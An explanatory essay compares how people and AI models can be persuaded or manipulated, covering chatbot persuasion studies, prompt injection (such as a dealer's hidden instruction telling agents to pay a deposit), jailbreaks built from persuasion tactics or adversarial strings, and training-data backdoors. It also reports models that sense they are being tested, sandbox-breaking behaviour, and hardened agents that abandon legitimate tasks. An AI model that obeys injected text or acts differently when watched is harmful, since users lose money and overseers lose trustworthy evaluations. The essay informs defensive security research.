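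The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. People were more vulnerable on harder questions, and more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Trust fell sharply when the style didn't suit the subject, which suggests that wording mattered. High trust alone wouldn't show this, because someone who knows little medicine might trust any fluent answer. People who repeatedly caught misleading explanations also became less trusting, so an attacker who used the method too often could be exposed.

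### From one conversation to a whole country

People in an experiment have agreed to read or listen, but a campaign has to find its audience first. Chen and colleagues use a two-step model from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. In its simplest form:

effect on the population = share reached and attending × average effect on them

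If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 2% of the population takes part in one, the population as a whole moves by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. An experiment that found a 10-point effect and an election study that found a 0.2-point effect could both be right.

*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) summarises a study of Fox News's arrival on American cable television. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. It raised the party's share of the vote by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, because most voters didn't watch it or were already Republicans.

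Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they thought traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk politics with a chatbot.

The two-step model explains only part of the gap between experiments and campaigns. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers reached their voters but still had no average effect on how they voted. The choice between two well-known candidates seems harder to influence than an opinion on a policy. When Hause Lin and colleagues tested this during the 2024 American presidential race, an AI chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is well below the AI's usual effect on policy opinions, though more than advertisements have typically achieved.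 Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

Decay accounts for more of the gap. If 2% of a population had the conversations in the 2026 study, the immediate effect on the whole population would be 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points. Ten months later it would be 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points. Even that could decide a very close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a margin of about 0.01 points. But a campaign can't know in advance that an election will be so close, and its opponents can use chatbots too.

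### Superhuman persuasion

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. People who share this expectation often cite exceptional human persuaders such as Jim Jones, who led hundreds of people to their deaths. They argue that a machine that knew more and could persist longer might do the same to far more people.

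Training can make chatbots more persuasive. In experiments published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger one. A company that trained a chatbot on millions of real sales might achieve more.

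Sceptics reply that Jones needed years of close control over his followers. The 2026 experiments also found no sign of an exceptionally persuasive person. Of the 275 people with individual estimates in the first two studies, none clearly outperformed the AI, and persuaders of the same kind differed little from one another. A short text conversation may give an exceptional persuader too little to work with. It could limit an AI too, especially if the AI's advantage comes from writing quickly, because people can read only so fast. There is also little sign that larger models would bring a sudden leap. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points.

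People also have interests that an argument may not change. In 2025 a writer on a prediction-market website promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no", and gave other users a month to talk him into "yes". Threats, cat pictures and daily messages failed for weeks. He gave in after users pledged about $4,000 to charity and one of them, whom he had met and liked, said that he had a side bet with his own son. The writer concluded that pressure from one side tends to provoke pressure from the other. Critics replied that peer pressure often builds instead, and that he had set his own price. One man's decision is weak evidence, but the donations gave him a new reason to say yes that an AI without money could not have offered.

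Sceptics also stress that people can leave a conversation. Participants in the 2026 experiments could do so after two exchanges and typically stayed for about six, but the researchers paid them around £12 an hour. Mercier's view that people are hard to influence fits the campaigns that had weak effects better than it fits these conversations.

Part of the dispute is over what "superhuman" means. AI is already more persuasive than skilled people under the same conditions, in short text conversations with paid strangers. The experiments fall far short of showing that it can convince almost anyone of almost anything, which is Armstrong's test. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. About half of the opponents still didn't support the policy, even though the proposals were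 ordinary political ones.

Nobody has yet shown how far repeated conversations could add to this. Suppose each one moves a person by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next. With one conversation a month, the shift just after each conversation would approach:

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

Daily conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade, so the limit could be much higher. But the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Cacioppo and Petty's students became harder to convince when they heard the same arguments too often, so a chatbot would need to keep finding new arguments.

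## How language models take in text, compared with people

In those experiments the chatbots did the persuading, but people also use language models to deal with persuaders for them. A car buyer can have an AI agent (a language model with tools such as a browser or an email account) read dealers' websites and arrange a purchase. The dealers then have to persuade the agent, which takes in nearly all the text it receives.

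### How a transformer reads

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most language models process these lists with a transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each of a transformer's many layers updates every token's numbers using the numbers of the tokens before it. This lets the model represent "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings".

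Engineers call the updating step "attention", although human attention leaves out most of what reaches the ears, and this step leaves out almost nothing. To update a token, the layer gives that token and each earlier one a score, *s*, for how relevant it is, using a rule the model learned in training. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

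Here exp(*s*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *s*, and the bottom of the fraction is the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all the tokens. A token with a larger weight contributes more to the update. Since exp(*s*) is always above zero, no weight is exactly zero, though a computer may round a tiny one down to zero.

Say the agent is working out how many owners a car has had, and the web page contains one relevant token with a score of 4 and one irrelevant token with a score of 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the irrelevant token's weight is:

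1 / (54.6 + 1) ≈ 1.8%

A thousand irrelevant tokens with a score of 0 would together have a weight of:

1,000 / (54.6 + 1,000) ≈ 95%

The relevant token would be left with about 5%, even though each irrelevant one has hardly any weight.

Real models do better than this because training can push the scores much further apart. If the relevant token scored 12 instead of 4, the thousand others would together get only 0.6% of the weight. Each layer also does several such calculations side by side, and later layers can discard what earlier ones passed on, so a weight in one layer is a poor guide to the final answer. Some models leave some tokens out of the full calculation. In a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, a first step that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens and passes only the top 2,048 on to the full calculation. That first step still has to examine every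 earlier token.

Irrelevant text can still make a language model less accurate. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and models got many more of them wrong. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that same year that models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long text than when it was near the start or end. Both teams tested models that are now long out of date, but the results show that a model can receive every word of a text and still use some of it poorly.

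### One stream of tokens

An agent's input usually combines the operator's standing orders, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as a dealer's web page. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that the model processes all of this as one stream, with no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Developers put markers between the parts, and they train models to prioritize the operator's orders over the user's and to be wary of orders in a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and they work only as well as the model has been trained to follow them.

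A dishonest car dealer could therefore hide a line on his web page, in white letters on a white background, that tells AI agents to pay him a deposit. The buyer would never see the line, but an agent that obeyed it would have fallen for a prompt injection. If the page instead falsely claims that the car has had one owner and the agent believes it, the dealer has deceived the agent as he might deceive a person.

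In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two channels again. In their system, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted pages. This prevents a command hidden in a page from adding a payment to the plan. It protects only against commands, so a false mileage can still affect which car the agent picks.

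Most agents have no such separation, so the harm depends on what they can reach. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, warns against letting an agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Under Meta's rule of thumb, an agent may have at most two of these without a person's approval. According to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), independent researchers found a similar combination in 98 of the 100 commercial and publicly available agents they reviewed. They scored the agents' design and defences, so the figure measures how many are exposed, not how many an attacker could take over.

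### The drive-through window

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan gave an influential account of the problem in their January 2026 Schneier on Security essay, which also recalls the fast-food telephone impostor. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer, and they ask why even an overworked employee would refuse.

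Schneier and Raghavan describe three kinds of defence. People have instincts about tone, motive and risk, which make them especially careful about anything they can't undo. They also learn social norms and remember who has helped or cheated them. At work, their employers give them procedures to follow and someone to ask. Together these defences give an employee a sense of context, which Schneier and Raghavan divide into what she sees and hears, who is making the request, and what is appropriate in her job. She weighs these against one another, so she may follow the rules even though a customer is shouting, or break them because her boss tells her to. If something feels wrong, the "interruption reflex" makes her pause and think again.

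Schneier and Raghavan argue that a language model flattens this context into similarities between pieces of text. A chatbot will say no if asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money, but it may not be able to tell whether it is running a restaurant's ordering system or answering a hypothetical question. Companies also train models to give an answer and to please, so a model tends to go ahead where an employee would ask her manager. Schneier and Raghavan mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when someone asked for 18,000 cups of water.

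They conclude that models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for tricks that would not fool a young child, including flattery, false urgency and appeals to what everyone else thinks. They don't know how much of this comes from the design of language models and how much from training, though they attribute the overconfidence and eagerness to please to training. They say an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two at once. A drive-through needs speed and security, so they advise limiting its system to food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager.

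The example makes people look somewhat better at resisting manipulation than they are, because an open demand for cash is about the easiest attack to recognise. The telephone impostor succeeded against managers who had all three defences, by supplying a false context in which his orders seemed appropriate. A fair comparison must include subtle attacks on both people and models.

### How often attacks succeed

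The claim had good support when Schneier and Raghavan made it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test of the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Some rival models did much worse.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that in some situations none of the testers' attacks worked, while in others one worked quickly.

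Attack success rates then fell quickly. By July 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The chances against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were higher, at 3.1% and 20.0%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for its newer model. PromptArmor, a firm that sells security products, ran its own test on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and published the results as *FrontierBreach*.

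| Model | Gray Swan, July | Gray Swan, September | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |

Sol's figures show how much the result depends on the test, so comparing 2.0% with 8.5% is not a sound basis for ranking Opus 5 above Astra. PromptArmor's test put the two models in the opposite order, though the difference is well within its margin of error. Its results for 22 models ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, so a statement about how gullible language models currently are means little unless it names a model.

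The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming task. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded one time in six, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. For a later model, Opus 4.8, working in a browser, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the protected Opus 5 browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

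A model that resists every attack in a test may still fail against attackers who have more time or better ideas. Gray Swan recruits such attackers through public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these contests in a paper written with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its newest models voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. The company acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

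### Are models still more gullible?

Nobody seems to have tried the same prompt injections on people, and doing so would make little sense, since people don't mistake a web page for their employer. The nearest human figures come from the hospital where 31% of staff clicked on a fake email about holidays and fewer than 2% on one about a password. A success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt on a model is low by comparison. However, the hospital researchers sent ordinary emails once to each person, while Gray Swan's contestants refined their attacks. On that evidence, the best models of late 2026 resist hidden instructions at least as well as busy employees resist a well-chosen fake email.

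A more direct comparison favours people. Phil Cuvin and colleagues reported in late 2025 that dark patterns on websites succeeded with agents in more than 70% of tasks and with people in 31%. More capable models and models that reasoned for longer did worse. Training against injection may not have helped these 2025 models, because a dark pattern contains no hidden order. The result fits Schneier and Raghavan's complaint that models miss the context of a request.

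Training has since supplied some of what they thought was missing. To test whether its models would obey strangers, OpenAI left instructions from other agents on a message board, such as to reveal private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of cases and Astra in none, although Astra still used the board 27% of the time. OpenAI also gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, a rough equivalent of the interruption reflex. In deliberately confusing office tasks, the policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

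Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that agents hardened against prompt injection by standard methods can learn to abandon a task whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attacker but also fails the user. Under one attack, an agent behind a filter that removed every suspicious document finished only 16% of its real tasks. Media literacy training has had a similar effect on some people, who became more sceptical of true news as well as false.

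In an experiment described in the same article, researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and Stockholm compared two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 successful attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods new to them. Attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in up to 11 against the other, probably because the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the thousands of training examples had little variety. When the researchers rewarded a tool for finding new techniques and trained agents to check each action against the user's request, off-the-shelf attacks almost never worked. An attacker who kept rewriting an attack for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the hardest cases.

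Schneier concluded in July 2026 that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that nobody had proved prevention impossible, and that a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

### Questions that keep a model working

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an input can make them write far too many. In 2025 Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid irrelevant puzzles in material that a model used to answer questions. The model still answered the user correctly but wrote up to 46 times as much reasoning first. The user may notice only a delay, while the operator pays for the extra computing.

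Such an input can also arise without an attacker. Chenrui Fan and colleagues gave models questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them. Reasoning models wrote much longer responses to these than to complete questions, and often noted early on that something was missing but kept going. Models that had not been trained to reason at length were quicker to point out that the question had no answer. Similarly, people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong seem to sense a difficulty but don't act on it.

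Developers can limit the number of tokens a model writes, so they don't have to predict whether it would ever finish. The limit caps the computation an attack can waste but doesn't prevent the attack. People usually get bored and stop long before they would reach such a limit, but a model has nothing like boredom unless training provides a substitute.

### Leaving, remembering and tiring

The car buyer can walk out of a dealership or never go in, but a model ordinarily responds to whatever its operator gives it. Anthropic made a small exception in 2025, when it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Developers can also train an agent to skip a suspicious page and carry on with the task.

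People and models lose track of sources in different ways. Four weeks after reading an untrustworthy source, the students in Hovland and Weiss's study had stopped discounting it. Within a conversation, a model keeps the exact words and the markers around them, but it can't see a face or call someone back, and it often has to rely on the text itself to identify who wrote it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust on an outside prompt injection test, but also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so learning to ignore orders in a web page evidently doesn't teach a model to doubt a user who claims to be in charge.

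A model doesn't get tired, but it can still be manipulated over a long conversation. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of eight models that anyone can download. Attacks spread over many messages succeeded up to 92% of the time in steering models towards forbidden content or unsafe actions. Slow frauds on people work in much the same way. Willison's remedy for models is to clear the conversation and start again, but a romance fraud victim's memory of the conversation can't be cleared.

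Attackers also benefit when a model has no memory of earlier conversations. A manager who has hung up on one fake policeman will be suspicious of the next, but the model responds to the hundredth attempt as it would to the first. That is why testers report success within 15 or 100 attempts. Operators can compensate by watching for repeated failures and blocking the attacker.

A conversation doesn't change the model itself, whereas anything a person hears may leave a trace in the brain. If an agent obeys a dealer's hidden instruction today, a fresh copy tomorrow will be unaffected, provided the agent saved nothing harmful in its notes. A lasting change to the model has to come through training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes added 250 doctored documents to the training text of several models. That was enough to make even the largest, with 13 billion parameters,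 produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Every copy of a model trained on such text has the same flaw.

### Practising on a copy

People differ, so a trick that works on one person may fail on another. Copies of a model are identical apart from some randomness in their replies, so an attack that works on one will probably work on millions, but the model's developer can correct all of them at once.

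One writer on AI risk argued some years ago that machines might be vulnerable to something close to the fictional basilisk, a sequence of words that gets its target to agree to anything or even change sides. An attacker who stole a copy of an AI could privately try vast numbers of inputs on it and keep the one that worked best. He presumed that nothing similar would work on people, since nobody can copy a person to practise on.

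Attackers can study many language models without stealing them, because companies publish them for anyone to download. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used such models to search automatically for strings of text that would make the models break their rules. The strings looked like nonsense to people, but they also worked on some commercial models that the team could not inspect. No one has found anything comparable that works on human readers. However, these attacks made a model break a particular rule on request, which is much less than lasting control over it.

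Defenders can also practise on copies of a model. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and in its own tests, resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Attackers still have an advantage when both sides practise equally, because they need only one attack to work, while defenders have to anticipate many.

The closest thing to rehearsing on a person is rehearsing on an imitation of them. Dezfouli and colleagues built an imitation for their adversary to practise on, though the adversary only steered choices between two squares on a screen. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used a language model to imitate each of them. The imitations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Predicting someone's survey answers is much easier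 than finding words that would change their mind, and so far nobody has shown that such an imitation helps with the harder task.

### Do the same tactics work on both?

Some tactics that influence people also influence models. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had 28,000 conversations with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, in which they asked it to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied 72% of the time when they used techniques from research on human persuasion, such as appealing to authority or making a small request before a large one, and 33% of the time when they didn't. Models learn from text that people wrote, in which deference and consistency are common, so they may reproduce these patterns without the feelings behind them.

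According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble con artists' tricks rather than crude commands. This is partly because training has made the crude commands fail. The trend also suggests that further progress in defenses will depend on the skills Schneier and Raghavan describe, such as judging who is asking and whether the request is normal.

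People and language models share only some of these vulnerabilities. Zou's nonsense strings would not sway a person, and an AI agent shopping for a car has no loneliness for a fraudster to exploit and no savings of its own to lose. The agent also can't be embarrassed into lending a stranger twenty euros, as Mercier was, though training may have made it so eager to please that it acts as if it can be.

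People are more vulnerable than models in several respects. Nearly all of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's students missed the clause that claimed their first-born child, but a model asked to look for unreasonable terms receives every clause as input. An agent will keep clicking through screens to decline an offer, while Luguri and Strahilevitz found that extra screens and pressure nearly quadrupled the share of people who accepted. Training also improves models much faster than people. Months of phishing lessons lowered the hospital staff's click rate by 1.7 percentage points, while Anthropic cut the 15-attempt rate from 5.5% to 2.0% between two models released about two months apart.

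These weaknesses also matter for AI agents, because the usual safeguard for a risky action is to ask a person. A buyer who has approved fifty harmless requests from her agent may approve the request to pay the dealer's deposit without reading it.
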